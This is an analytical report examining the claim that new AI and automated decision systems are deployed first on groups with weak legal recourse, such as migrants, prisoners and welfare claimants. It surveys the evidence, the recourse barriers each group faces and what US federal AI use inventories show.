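# Where AI systems are deployed first, and what it means for oversight

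## The claim that new AI is tried first on people with little power

Many researchers and campaigners argue that governments and companies try new artificial intelligence (AI) systems first on people who can do little about mistakes, such as migrants, prisoners, welfare claimants and civilians in war zones. A recent example is Asylum Text Analytics, a tool that US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) uses to flag asylum applications for extra scrutiny and to monitor the lawyers and preparers behind them as a network. In *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, the immigration attorney Camille Mackler (2026) reports that, according to records from freedom-of-information litigation, the agency extended the tool across the country before anyone had approved the privacy assessment that federal law requires. USCIS does not tell applicants when the tool has flagged them,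 and officers need special authorisation to raise its findings in an interview, so an applicant who was wrongly flagged would have trouble finding out that there was anything to dispute.

An AI system here means software that produces a score, classification, prediction or text that somebody uses in a decision. Current systems mostly derive their behaviour from large amounts of data. Some of the best-known cases in this debate involve simpler automation, such as benefit cards and online eligibility forms, and the writers who make the claim discuss the two together. Deployment means that an organisation uses a system on real cases with real consequences. A pilot is a deployment that the organisation declares limited in scale and time, though a mistake can still harm the person affected. The groups named above all have weak recourse, meaning a poor practical chance of learning of a decision,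 contesting it before an independent body and getting a remedy.

"Test" is the most confusing of these terms. Writers who object that agencies test systems on migrants or the poor usually mean that agencies use unproven systems in their ordinary operations. They seldom mean a trial with a measured outcome and a standard that the system could fail. Without such a trial, an agency can use a system for years and learn very little about whether it works.

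### Where the claim comes from

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks traces her version of the claim to a conversation around 2000 with a young mother on public assistance, whom she calls Dorothy Allen. Allen received her benefits on an electronic card. In an interview with Sam Adler-Bell (2018), *The High-Tech Poorhouse*, Eubanks recalled Allen saying that the card was more convenient than paper food stamps, but that her caseworker used it to track her purchases, and that middle-class people ought to pay attention because "they're coming for you next". Eubanks had already told the story in a magazine article after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. In that article, which Patheos excerpted as *Want to Predict the Future of Surveillance?*, she also paraphrases Allen as saying that poor women are the test subjects for surveillance technology. If the paraphrase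 is fair, a welfare recipient talking about her payment card made the claim before any academic did.

The best-known phrase for this idea comes from Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018). She wrote that poor people make convenient test subjects because they offer "low rights environments" where few expect political accountability or transparency, a passage the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet quotes in her 2018 review for Jotwell. In a radio interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Algorithms Worsen Inequality*, Eubanks described these environments as places where people already expect to trade one right, such as privacy, for another, such as food or housing. She also predicted that, after fifty years of digital experiments in public services, the designers would be turning to Social Security, disability, unemployment insurance and Medicare, on which the middle class depends.

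Her evidence is three case histories: Indiana's automated welfare eligibility, a Los Angeles system for matching homeless people with housing, and a model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts child abuse and neglect. She told Adler-Bell that she arranged them in order of difficulty, from an obvious failure to a system whose builders had done everything that progressive critics ask for. This works well for teaching, but cases chosen this way are not a representative sample. Even Russell-Prywata, a sympathetic reader, wondered in *Book Review* whether sceptics needed more context to see that the problem went beyond a few tragic cases.

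*Technological Testing Grounds* (2020), by Petra Molnar, a researcher at the Refugee Law Lab in Canada, makes a similar argument about borders. She wrote the report for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, after interviewing more than 40 refugees, asylum seekers and other migrants in Belgium and Greece and holding 35 further meetings with officials, companies, academics and civil society groups. She argues that conflict zones and refugee camps become "sites of experimentation" while other countries keep the power to innovate. She blames limited recourse for migrants, thin regulation, the influence of private contractors and an atmosphere of emergency that keeps scrutiny away. Many of the people she met in Brussels did not know which technologies they had encountered on their journeys. Their testimony is good evidence of how little people can see of the systems used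 on them, but a poor source for the order in which those systems arrived. In *Territorial and Digital Borders and Migrant Vulnerability Under a Pandemic Crisis* (2021), Molnar says directly that people on the move serve as guinea pigs for surveillance tools that later reach the wider population.

Derya Ozkul, a sociologist at the University of Warwick who studied the algorithms of European immigration authorities, said in Context's *Q&A* (2025) that governments "can play with" migrants "because they don't have many rights". She expects the same technologies to turn up in courts and doctors' appointments. But the uses she found were more modest than "play with" suggests, and no country had automated the asylum decision itself. Caseworkers still interviewed applicants and made the decisions, helped by software for tasks such as transcribing the interview or checking the applicant's dialect.

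Mackler notes that noncitizens have the weakest constitutional protection in the United States, and that courts defer most to the government in their cases. She also points to the watchlists and biometric databases that officials built for immigration enforcement after September 2001, which later became part of surveillance that affects everyone. She expects AI to spread the same way, because applying a targeting model developed on immigrants to citizens would require different data but no new legal theory.

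All these writers make a claim about who is exposed to new systems first, which is easy to confuse with a claim about who bears the greater burden. Eubanks (2018) writes in *The Digital Poorhouse* that migrants, the poor and people of colour bear a much heavier burden of monitoring than advantaged groups do, and The Century Foundation, an American think tank, argues that surveillance is altogether different for people at the bottom of the social scale. Both could be right even if every system had been used on the rich first.

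### Doctorow's curve

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, turned the observation into something like a general law, which he calls the "shitty technology adoption curve". In *Affordances* (2019), a note on his site Craphound to accompany a short story about facial recognition, he argued that terrible technological ideas are used first on poor and powerless people, then refined and normalised until they reach everybody else. In *The Shitty Tech Adoption Curve Has a Business Model*, on his blog Pluralistic, he placed prisoners, migrants, children, mental patients and benefits recipients at the bottom of the curve. He wrote that anyone who ate dinner under a surveillance camera two decades earlier was probably in a maximum-security prison, whereas anyone who does so now has probably bought a home automation system.

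The fullest statement came in March 2025, in Pluralistic's *The future of Amazon coders is the present of Amazon warehouse workers*. Doctorow argues that a company cannot impose an abusive technology on the rich and powerful first, because "when they complain, they get results", so it must start with people who have no power and work upwards. He also claims that people can use this curve to predict how such a technology will affect them, by looking at how organisations now use it on people with less social power, and that Amazon's programmers should therefore study its warehouses.

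This claim reverses a standard finding about who adopts innovations first. In the sociologist Everett Rogers's account, which The Open University's *Adopter categorisation* summarises, a few "innovators" adopt first, other early adopters and then most of the population follow, and "laggards" come last. The innovators tend to be rich, educated and well connected, according to a summary of the research by the blogger chsasank, *Technology is a Source of Socioeconomic Inequality*. Trying an unproven product takes spare money, because it may turn out to be worthless. Both accounts can be true, because Rogers describes people who choose a product and use it themselves, while in Doctorow's cases a prison or a benefits office chooses the product and prisoners or claimants bear the consequences.

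Doctorow's thesis has two weaknesses. It covers only "abusive" technologies, and unless we can identify those before seeing who gets them first, the curve will fit any outcome. The second weakness matters more for safety. Doctorow says that early use sands down a technology's rough edges, which implies that someone fixes the faults and people further up the curve get a better product. That would be unjust to the people at the bottom, but it would not mislead anyone about how well the system works. The worry about misleading evidence applies only if early faults persist. Some faults could be fixed while others persist if operators repair what bothers them, such as crashes and slow processing, and leave the errors that affect only the subjects, but whether they do this is an empirical question.

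### Four senses of "first"

Much of the disagreement over whether new AI is tried first on people with little power is about what "first" means. A hypothetical program listens to people speak and estimates how likely their account is to be false. The law in the country where it appears requires an independent accuracy test and notice to the speaker, except in prisons.

| Year | User and subjects | What a wrong score does | What is new |
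|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A private bank, on 2,000 wealthy clients who report fraud | Triggers a second phone call | The technique |
| 2 | An asylum office, in 300 interviews | Counts towards refusal | The gravity of the stakes |
| 3 | A motor insurer, on 4 million claims | Delays a payment | The scale |
| 4 | A prison, in 900 disciplinary hearings | Lengthens a sentence | The missing safeguards |

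The technique was first used on bank clients. Asylum seekers were the first who risked a serious loss from it, motorists were the first to be subjected to it in large numbers, and prisoners were the first to be subjected to it without safeguards that the law requires elsewhere. A sceptic can therefore truthfully say that the system started with the rich, and a campaigner that it started with refugees. Real systems such as facial age estimation also have mixed histories.

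All four count here as first deployments, as long as the speaker says which sense of "first" they mean, but the senses are far from equally important for safety. A bank's experience with second phone calls is a poor guide to what happens when the same score can lead to someone being sent back to a war. The prison has no test of the program's accuracy, so after a year of hearings its managers know how often they used it but not how often it was wrong.

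To establish a pattern, the evidence must also show that deployment is preferential, meaning that first deployments fall on a group more often than its share of comparable decisions would predict. Suppose a government makes a million weighty decisions a year, 50,000 of them about asylum seekers, and introduces forty new systems. If two of the forty are used first on asylum seekers, that matches the group's 5 per cent share of decisions. Ten would be five times its share. A collection of ten well-documented cases doesn't show how many systems were introduced or how many decisions were made in total. Nearly all the evidence that Eubanks, Molnar and Doctorow offer for the order of deployment has this problem.

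### The argument in five premises

Put together, and with the gaps filled in, the case runs as follows.

1. New systems reach groups with weak recourse first.
2. Weak recourse is part of the reason.
3. Overseers see fewer of the failures there than they would see elsewhere.
4. The organisations that deploy the systems read the silence as success.
5. The systems then spread to other people.

Early use therefore gives false assurance. When the system reaches the wider public, its record is clean because the people it was first used on had little power.

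The conclusion does not depend equally on all five premises. It holds even if premise 2 is false, because if agencies started with asylum seekers purely because the backlog is long, the lack of complaints would mislead them just as much. The motive matters for blame, and for whether stronger appeal rights would change where systems are deployed. The argument also does not need a general pattern. If a single system starts with people who cannot complain, and its owner then extends it because few complaints came in, the argument applies to that system, however other systems are deployed.

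To refute the claim about order, a critic would need a reasonably complete, dated list of deployments showing that groups with weak recourse received no more than their share. The critic would need to show this separately for each sense of "first", because a finding that most new techniques begin with well-paid office workers would not refute the claim about grave stakes.

Tushnet raises a serious doubt about the claim that new AI is tried first on people with little power because they cannot resist it. Eubanks asks designers whether they could get away with their tool if they aimed it at anyone but poor and working people. Tushnet thinks this is too optimistic about how much everyone else would resist, since Americans barely resist corporate targeting and put up with airport screening, from which the better-off buy partial exemption. If better-off people submit too, an inability to resist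 cannot be the whole explanation for starting with the poor. The builders Eubanks interviewed instead spoke of triage, since Los Angeles had 58,000 homeless people and very few places to offer them. The causal claim would fail if groups with similar caseloads and budgets received new systems at the same rate, whether their recourse was weak or strong.

Failures can go unnoticed when the people affected don't contest them. In 2006 Indiana signed a $1.4 billion contract to replace local caseworkers with online forms and regional call centres. A mistake on a form, even one made by the state or its contractor, could count as the applicant's failure to cooperate. Eubanks says that most people who are told they are ineligible do not try again, and a wrong refusal that nobody contests looks the same in the figures as a correct one. Operators may also look for different errors from the ones that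 the people affected fear. At a talk reported by Harvard Law School, Eubanks said that families in Allegheny County feared the model would wrongly flag them, while the staff who screened calls worried that it would miss abuse.

But people with weak recourse sometimes have energetic advocates. The public knows that USCIS deployed its tool nationwide before the privacy assessment because advocates sued for the records, and few commercial products attract that sort of attention. An independent check of randomly chosen cases from groups with weak and strong recourse could settle the matter. Reviewers would look for harmful errors, meaning wrong outputs that deprived somebody of liberty, income, legal status or life, and work out what proportion had already come to light through complaints, appeals or reports. If the proportion were the same in both groups, premise 3 would be false.

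The writers above argue least for the step from silence to success. Indiana's governor cancelled the ten-year contract after three years, so if he mistook the outcome for success, he did not do so for long. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the American immigration agencies, found that the department had not done enough to show that its AI systems comply with the rules on risk management, including those on documenting tests. An agency in that position may be mistaking silence for success, or it may be expanding its tools without asking for any evidence. In the second case nobody inside the agency has been falsely assured, although an outside buyer might still take years of use without apparent trouble as a recommendation. Premise 4 would fail if internal files showed that managers looked for errors independently of complaints and made expansion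 depend on what they found.

The premise that systems spread is the easiest to illustrate and perhaps the hardest to test fairly, because systems that spread beyond prisons or border posts are easier to notice than those that stayed there or were abandoned. A fair test would follow systems from their first deployment. The premise would fail if most of them were never used beyond their first group, and the conclusion would weaken if owners revalidated their systems before using them on each new group. It also matters what counts as the same system, since the householder in Doctorow's example owns the camera and can switch it off.

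## What weak legal recourse consists of

A claimant or asylum seeker who gets a wrong decision has to persuade an institution to change it. To do that, she has to learn that the decision went against her and that software played a part, and she needs enough of the reasons to see the mistake. The law has to give her a way to challenge the decision, and she has to be willing to use it despite the risk of retaliation by the agency or the guards. She usually needs help from somebody who knows the procedure. Whoever hears the challenge has to be independent of the people who made the decision, and the remedy has to come in time to help her.

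A person with moderate odds of success at each step has small odds of success overall. Suppose a thousand people receive a wrong decision. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Step | Share who get past it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a system was used | 60% | 600 |
| Access to reasons | 70% | 420 |
| A right to challenge | 90% | 378 |
| No fear of retaliation | 80% | 302 |
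| Legal help | 50% | 151 |
| An independent forum | 80% | 121 |
| A timely remedy | 70% | 85 |

Each percentage applies only to the people who reached that step, so multiplying them does not assume that the steps are unrelated. No single percentage looks scandalous, but together they leave more than 900 of the thousand errors uncorrected. Giving everyone a free lawyer would double the number corrected to about 170. A perfectly independent tribunal would add only 21, because most people drop out before they reach it.

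The calculation is too pessimistic in some respects. People sometimes win without a lawyer, and one person's win can change a rule for everyone else. Someone who files a complaint and loses has still put the problem on record.

### Migrants

American immigration courts are a real example of this arithmetic. *Legal Representation in Immigration Court* (Kocher, 2026) examines asylum applicants whose cases ended after October 2024. Judges ruled on the merits in 53 per cent of cases where the applicant had a lawyer and 19 per cent of cases where they didn't. Among applicants who received such a ruling, 25 per cent of those with lawyers won asylum or some other relief, compared with 7 per cent of those without. Together, these rates mean that about 13 in every 100 applicants with a lawyer succeeded, compared with just over 1 in every 100 without.

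*Access to Counsel in Immigration Court, Revisited* (Eagly, Shafer and Moulton, 2025) reports that 64 per cent of people with counsel avoided deportation between 2013 and 2024, compared with 14 per cent of people without. Having a lawyer does not explain the whole gap, as the paper cautions, because many lawyers pick cases they think they can win.

Immigrants facing deportation may bring a lawyer, but the government does not have to pay for one, because courts class deportation as a civil matter and the constitutional right to appointed counsel covers only criminal prosecutions. Eagly and colleagues put the share with a lawyer at 37 per cent for cases completed between 2007 and 2012 and 52 per cent for the next twelve years. Kocher puts it at about 34 per cent for the 2026 fiscal year as of July, the lowest since 2010. In the summer of 2026, a volunteer coordinator in Sacramento checked the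 court's list for one morning and found no lawyer listed for any of the 57 people on it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Immigrants also receive poor notice. USCIS does not tell asylum applicants about its flags, and some immigrants do not learn that they have a hearing. Lawyers told Michigan Public (2025) that hearing dates change and that letters go to old or incorrect addresses. A judge can then order the person deported in their absence. By Kocher's count, 93 per cent of the people who received such orders had no lawyer.

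The forum is also not independent in the ordinary sense. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, as do the members of the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews their decisions. A federal employment tribunal ruled in March 2026 that the Attorney General can dismiss immigration judges without cause, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The administration had already cut the board from 28 seats to 15. Bustillo and Mukherjee (2026), in *An immigration court few have heard of is quietly shaping policy*, found that the board backed the government's lawyers in 97 per cent of the decisions it published in 2025, at least 30 percentage points above the average for the previous sixteen years. The board publishes only a few dozen precedents out of tens of thousands of appeals, so the 97 per cent figure doesn't measure an ordinary appellant's chance of losing. But those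 precedents bind every immigration judge in the country. The department says the decisions are straightforward readings of clear statutes.

The board's decisions can be appealed to the regular federal courts, which owe it a good deal of deference. In *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, the Supreme Court held in March 2026 that an appeals court may reverse the board on whether mistreatment amounts to persecution only if any reasonable adjudicator would have to disagree with it. Sarah Paoletti, who directs a law clinic at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026) that federal judges had been the backstop for what remains of asylum protection. However, the decision was unanimous, and Dallas explains in *Court unanimously sides with government in immigration dispute* that the justices were reaffirming a standard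 from 1992, so the weakness is much older than the present administration. If software contributes to a mistaken finding, an appeals court may have to let it stand even when the court thinks it is probably wrong.

Britain's weak points are scarce legal advice and long waits. People refused asylum by the Home Office, the interior ministry, can appeal to a tribunal outside the ministry, and legal aid covers asylum cases in principle. But they have only 14 days to appeal, and the migrants' rights group Migrants Organise (2026) says legal aid firms have cut back so far that many people reach the appeal without ever having had advice. Immigration and asylum appeals took 61 weeks on average in early 2026, up from 23 at the start of 2013, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* In the last quarter of 2025, 36 per cent of asylum appeals succeeded,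 according to official figures in GB News' *Asylum seeker appeals backlog hits new record high*. The government wants to replace the tribunal with a body of independent adjudicators, which it says will end unacceptable delays (statement printed by LBC, 2026).

### Prisoners

American prisoners used to sue often, and in 1996 Congress passed the Prison Litigation Reform Act to stop what its supporters called a flood of frivolous cases. Under the Act, a court must dismiss a suit unless the prisoner has first completed every stage of the prison's own grievance procedure, for which some states set deadlines of two or three days. Prisoners have to pay the filing fee, usually in instalments, and after three dismissals they generally have to pay it in advance. The Act also limits the fees a winning prisoner's lawyer can recover to 150 per cent of the damages, which tend to be small. *Slamming the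 Courthouse Door* (Fenster and Schlanger 2021), which argues that Congress should repeal the Act, reports that prisoners had a lawyer in 7.6 per cent of their civil rights cases in 2020. In federal civil cases that did not involve prisoners, the figure was 89.8 per cent.

The Act's most important rule for software restricts compensation for mental or emotional harm unless there was also a physical injury. A wrong risk score can put someone in harsher conditions for years without physically injuring him. Fenster and Schlanger describe the case of Roy Harper, who sued after his prison classified him as an escape risk and moved him to worse housing. The court treated his claim for emotional suffering as frivolous because the Act barred such damages.

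Prisoners' filings fell from 38,262 in the 1996 fiscal year to 26,095 in 1997 (Schlanger 2021, *Prison and Jail Civil Rights/Conditions Cases*). Prisoners filed 24.5 cases per thousand people behind bars in 1995 and 12.1 in 2018. The success rate also fell, from 13.8 per cent in 1995 to 9.1 per cent in 2006, though it should have risen if the Act had mainly removed hopeless cases. By 2020 it had recovered only to 12.8 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for all federal civil cases. Schlanger's measure is generous, since it counts settlements and voluntary dismissals as successes. These rates imply roughly 5,400 successful cases in 1995 and 2,000 in 2006, although the number of people behind bars grew by about 40 per cent over that period.

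The Act's supporters were right that lawsuits were increasing. The number rose by 60 per cent between 1991 and 1995, about twice as fast as the incarcerated population. But the Act does not fully explain who sues, since filing rates vary widely between states under the same federal statute. In 2018 prisoners in Illinois filed 38.5 cases per thousand, while prisoners in Wyoming filed 2.5.

A prisoner whose case survives may still have to prove what an official was thinking. Since *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a prisoner who says that staff ignored a danger to his health or safety must show that they actually knew of it. An officer who relied on a program that rated the danger as low can answer that he did not know. Prison Legal News' *Study Finds Just 1% of Prisoner's Eighth Amendment Claims Succeed* reports on 1,488 complaints of cruel and unusual punishment from 2018 to 2022 that Business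 Insider reporters reviewed. Prisoners won 11 cases and settled another 14 per cent. The reporters included every case that reached a ruling on appeal, so the sample probably differs from typical cases. Prisoners with a lawyer settled 31 per cent of their cases, compared with 9 per cent for those without.

Prisoners also have more reason than most people to fear retaliation, since the staff they complain about control where they live and work. Nathaniel Brazill alleged that officials took away his job as a prison law clerk after he complained to a state senator. Fenster and Schlanger write that the court found his claim plausible, but that he got no compensation because he had no physical injury.

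### Welfare claimants

On paper, American welfare recipients have the best legal position of the four groups. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state may not cut off welfare payments until it has given the recipient notice, reasons and a hearing before an impartial official, where she can speak and question witnesses. The justices reasoned that someone who lives on the payments cannot wait for an error to be discovered later. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court let the government stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing. Neither case gives claimants the right to a free lawyer.

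A hearing helps only if the person knows the reasons for the decision. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funds fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began to use a proprietary algorithm. Because of the cut, she could no longer stay in her family home. The contractor had neither disclosed the factors in the calculation nor explained her result, so she could dispute the total but not any step that led to it. She sued, and the court agreed with her because of the missing disclosure and explanation.

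A good procedure can also fail if it puts the burden of proof on the claimant. Normally an agency that wants money back must show that the claimant received too much. Australia's Robodebt scheme instead calculated debts from averaged annual income and left people to disprove them. Under such a rule, claimants lose if they no longer have their old payslips or never saw the letter notifying them of the debt.

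Since 2013, most benefit claimants in Britain have had to ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider its decision before they can appeal. The Institute for Fiscal Studies finds that this step reduces the number of appeals. Presumably some claimants get the right answer sooner and others give up, but the drop in appeals doesn't show how many fall into each group. Those who continue to the tribunal wait 35 weeks on average, about twice as long as in early 2013. Tribunals now adjourn between a fifth and a quarter of social security hearings on the day.

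### Civilians in war

A civilian whose house an army bombs by mistake usually has no legal recourse. Armies seldom tell a bereaved family why they chose a target, let alone whether software suggested it. If the family did find out, its own country's courts normally could not hear a claim against a foreign state for its forces' actions in an armed conflict. The International Court of Justice upheld that immunity in 2012, even for atrocities by Nazi Germany. The attacking country's courts may not hear the claim either. American law lets people sue the federal government for negligence, but excludes claims that arise abroad and claims from combat in wartime. Commanders sometimes offer condolence payments, but the family has no right to one.

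European courts have gone somewhat further. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had to answer for the deaths of civilians in Basra, where its army had taken on the powers of a government. In 2022 a court in The Hague ordered the Netherlands to compensate Afghans whose compound Dutch forces had bombed, but only fifteen years after the attack.

### Poverty, vulnerability, consent and votes

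Having weak recourse is different from being poor, because money helps people with only some of the steps. In the United States, a penniless man accused of burglary gets a free lawyer and an independent judge. An asylum seeker with savings can hire an excellent lawyer but still has to argue before a judge whom the Attorney General can dismiss.

Weak legal recourse is different from vulnerability, which is how badly a mistake would hurt someone, and from lack of consent. A patient under anaesthetic is extremely vulnerable, but the hospital keeps records and her family can sue. Taxpayers don't consent to audits but can challenge the results in court, whereas a phone customer who clicks "agree" may be giving up her right to go to court.

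Political voice is the hardest to separate from legal recourse, and an influential theory of American constitutional law treats recourse as a substitute for voice. In a footnote to *Carolene Products*, a 1938 case, the Supreme Court suggested that judges should look harder at laws aimed at "discrete and insular minorities", because ordinary politics may not protect them. The legal scholar John Hart Ely later built an account of judicial review on this idea, and Katyal wants to extend it to AI. If Ely was right, people without votes should get the most searching review, but courts give some of the least searching review to noncitizens, who cannot vote in federal elections.

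### Hard cases

American veterans who claimed benefits had weak legal recourse until 1988, even though veterans have long been among the most popular causes in Congress. Federal law barred the courts from reviewing most decisions about their benefits, and a fee limit dating from the Civil War kept lawyers from charging them more than $10. The Supreme Court upheld that limit as late as 1985. In 1988 Congress created a special court for veterans' appeals, and on the whole their recourse is no longer weak. The Department of Veterans Affairs now has to help claimants gather evidence and give them the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is evenly balanced.

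Children cannot vote and can seldom bring a case alone, but their recourse depends mostly on which adults act for them. English parents who challenge a local authority over support for a child with special educational needs win close to 100 per cent of the time, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies. Parents or their lawyers have noticed this, and appeals rose from 7.7 per hundred requests for an assessment in 2016–17 to 18.1 in 2025–26. Unaccompanied children in American immigration courts have no comparable adult to act for them. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Immigration Court Legal Representation Dashboard* estimates that 55 per cent of those whose cases ended in the first eight months of 2026 never had a lawyer. In August, 84 per cent of their completed cases ended with the child required to leave the country.

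Legal recourse is strong for some workers and weak for others. Workers who bring federal discrimination cases succeed 64 per cent of the time on Schlanger's measure, five times the rate for prisoners, and fewer than one in five of them sue without a lawyer. But a sacked worker knows that something has happened to her, while an applicant rejected by screening software may be told only that the company chose somebody else, and not that a program was involved or what it got wrong.

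Consumers are the most awkward case for the definition. Many American companies' contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator, and since a 2011 Supreme Court decision they can also bar customers from bringing class actions. That case concerned a $30 charge, which hardly anybody would pursue alone. If recourse counts as weak without an independent public forum, millions of comfortable Americans have weak recourse against their phone company. The claim that new AI systems are used first on people with weak recourse then becomes almost impossible to refute.

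Legal recourse is better assessed by decision than by person. An asylum seeker who buys a faulty kettle has much the same rights as any other customer, and bankers have worse remedies when an airline wrongly bills them than when the tax authority does. A fair test of preferential deployment would therefore compare decisions that are about equally serious but differ in how easily people can contest them. In that comparison, a bank wrongly freezing the account that receives someone's wages would count for much more than a wrong phone bill.

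### When advocates win

These groups' lawyers are often very good and sometimes win, which is evidence that the groups are not powerless. In February 2026 the Justice Department published a rule that would have cut the deadline for many immigration appeals from 30 days to 10 and made dismissal without review the default. Five immigrant rights organisations sued, and a federal judge struck down those parts of the rule within weeks. Other parts survived, including shorter timetables for written arguments, and an appeal still costs $1,030 (Sury 2026, *New BIA Procedural Rules*). Even so, every later appellant kept the longer deadline, including people who had never heard of the lawsuit.

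The table of invented odds leaves out victories like this because it treats each person's case separately. A group whose members rarely succeed individually can still force an agency to change course. Funding for ordinary cases can also grow. State and local spending on lawyers for people facing deportation is set to rise from about $260 million in 2025 to more than $500 million in 2027, according to the Vera Institute of Justice.

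But lawsuits over rules leave many problems unaddressed, and their gains can be lost. The judge in the appeals case objected mainly that the department had skipped public consultation, so the department can try again after holding one. In *Franco-Gonzalez v. Holder* (2013), detained immigrants with serious mental disabilities won the right to an appointed representative, and the government later funded representatives in other states too. Eagly and colleagues report that in April 2025 the government ended this funding everywhere except Arizona, California and Washington, where the court's order still applied.

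Advocates also need a client who knows that something is wrong. The West Virginia woman could see that she had lost $58,000 of care, but an asylum applicant may be refused without learning that they were flagged.

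## What government inventories and registers show

A preference ratio measures preferential deployment. It is a group's share of first high-stakes deployments divided by its share of comparable decisions. A ratio above 1 means the group receives more than its proportional share of those deployments.

It is hard to decide which decisions are comparable. All three rows describe one invented country, whose agencies have introduced 50 new systems for decisions about individuals. Ten of those systems were used on migrants first.

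| What a wrong decision can cost | New systems | Systems that started with migrants | Migrants' share of such decisions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any money, liberty or legal status | 50 | 10 (20%) | 4 million of 100 million (4%) | 5 |
| Main income, liberty or legal status | 30 | 9 (30%) | 3 million of 20 million (15%) | 2 |
| Liberty or legal status | 20 | 8 (40%) | 2.5 million of 5 million (50%) | 0.8 |

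A campaigner who counts every tax bill and parking fine finds that migrants get five times their share. The interior ministry counts only decisions about liberty and legal status, and finds that migrants get less than their share. Both calculations are correct, but they use different definitions of what to count. For safety, the best definition is probably one that includes losing a main income but excludes parking fines, because it comes closest to capturing the losses that make an error harmful.

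Even then, the ratio of 2 depends on nine systems. If agencies chose where to start at random, in proportion to the number of decisions, nine or more of the thirty systems would start with migrants about 3 per cent of the time. If researchers had misread the records and three of the nine had started with another group, the ratio would fall to 1.3, and chance alone would produce a ratio at least that high 29 per cent of the time.

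### The American inventory

No government publishes the figures for this calculation, but the United States comes closest. Federal agencies outside defence and intelligence must list their uses of AI every year, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the lists. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact, meaning the output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* rebuilds the figures from OMB's file and breaks them down by department.

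| Department | Uses listed | High-impact uses | Share of all high-impact uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 48% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 26% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 12% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 7% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | under 1% |
| All others | 1,905 | 30 | 7% |

The Department of Veterans Affairs lists more high-impact uses than Justice and Homeland Security combined, even though veterans' recourse is no longer weak on the whole. These figures count against the simple claim that governments keep their most consequential AI for people who cannot challenge it. The department runs a large hospital system, and 166 of its uses support health and medical care, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). GovExec's examples of its high-impact uses include a program that summarises clinical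 data and a voice robot for call centres.

Not all of the high-impact AI uses at Homeland Security affect people with little recourse. The department also screens airline passengers, and its high-impact uses have included a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water and a program that scored the CVs of job applicants at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

Someone who believes the claim can fairly object that these raw counts should be divided by the number of decisions each department makes. The result depends on which decisions are counted, and the inventory doesn't show which to count. Border officers inspect several hundred million travellers a year, while veterans' clinics hold more than a hundred million appointments. If each passport check and medical appointment counts as one decision, Homeland Security makes far more decisions than Veterans Affairs and has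 a much lower ratio. If only arrests, detentions and deportations count for Homeland Security, its ratio could easily be the higher of the two.

The inventory lists uses of AI, most of which are probably not first deployments. Private hospitals may have used a medical program on the list for years before a veteran encountered it.

### What the count leaves out

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not contribute to the inventory, so it cannot include the civilians whom American forces may harm in war. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also exempts national security systems and most basic and applied research. Agencies may also withhold entries from the public on grounds allowed by freedom-of-information law, but not to avoid embarrassment or hide breaches of the law. The Department of Justice (2025) said it had withheld some information from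 its previous inventory because the information was sensitive for law enforcement.

The reporting rules also obscure AI use by some comfortable people, including federal office workers. Agencies may report twenty common office uses collectively, such as drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. If "first" refers to the technique, federal office workers were probably among the first people in government to encounter generative AI, but few of their uses appear as separate entries.

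Agencies also decide which of their own uses to label high-impact. Certain uses, including many in law enforcement, get the label by default, but officials can decide that a particular use does not qualify. They did so 110 times in 2025. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 46 such decisions among Homeland Security's active uses in January, compared with 51 uses that kept the label. If all 110 were counted as high-impact, the department's share of all high-impact uses would rise from 12 to about 18 per cent, and Veterans Affairs would still have at least 39 per cent.

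Officials usually justify these decisions by saying that the software supports a human decision and is not a principal basis for it. One example is ELITE, a tool that the software company Palantir built for ICE. The department describes its output as address data extracted from records such as warrants, which officers check before they act. If that is all the tool does, the decision is reasonable, because looking up an address is clerical work. But *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites later reporting and sworn testimony that ICE also uses the tool to find "target rich" areas, where it expects many people it could deport. If so, the tool helps decide where officers go, which gives it a larger part in arrests than looking up addresses would.

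In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) calls the Department of Homeland Security's reliance on human review a fallacy. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that high-impact AI usually informs a human, so it can be very hard to say whether it is a principal basis for the decision. She would ask whether the software plays any part in the decision, which is easier to establish. That test would also cover a good deal of harmless software, which agencies would have to document.

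Offices have applied the current test for high-impact uses inconsistently. Brookings found that ICE did not label a use high-impact when its output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection (CBP) applied the label to the same kind of use. Two Justice Department offices listed what seems to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one labeled it high-impact. Among the uses that Brookings could match between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, 32 lost their high-risk status, including nine Justice Department law enforcement uses, and eight gained it.

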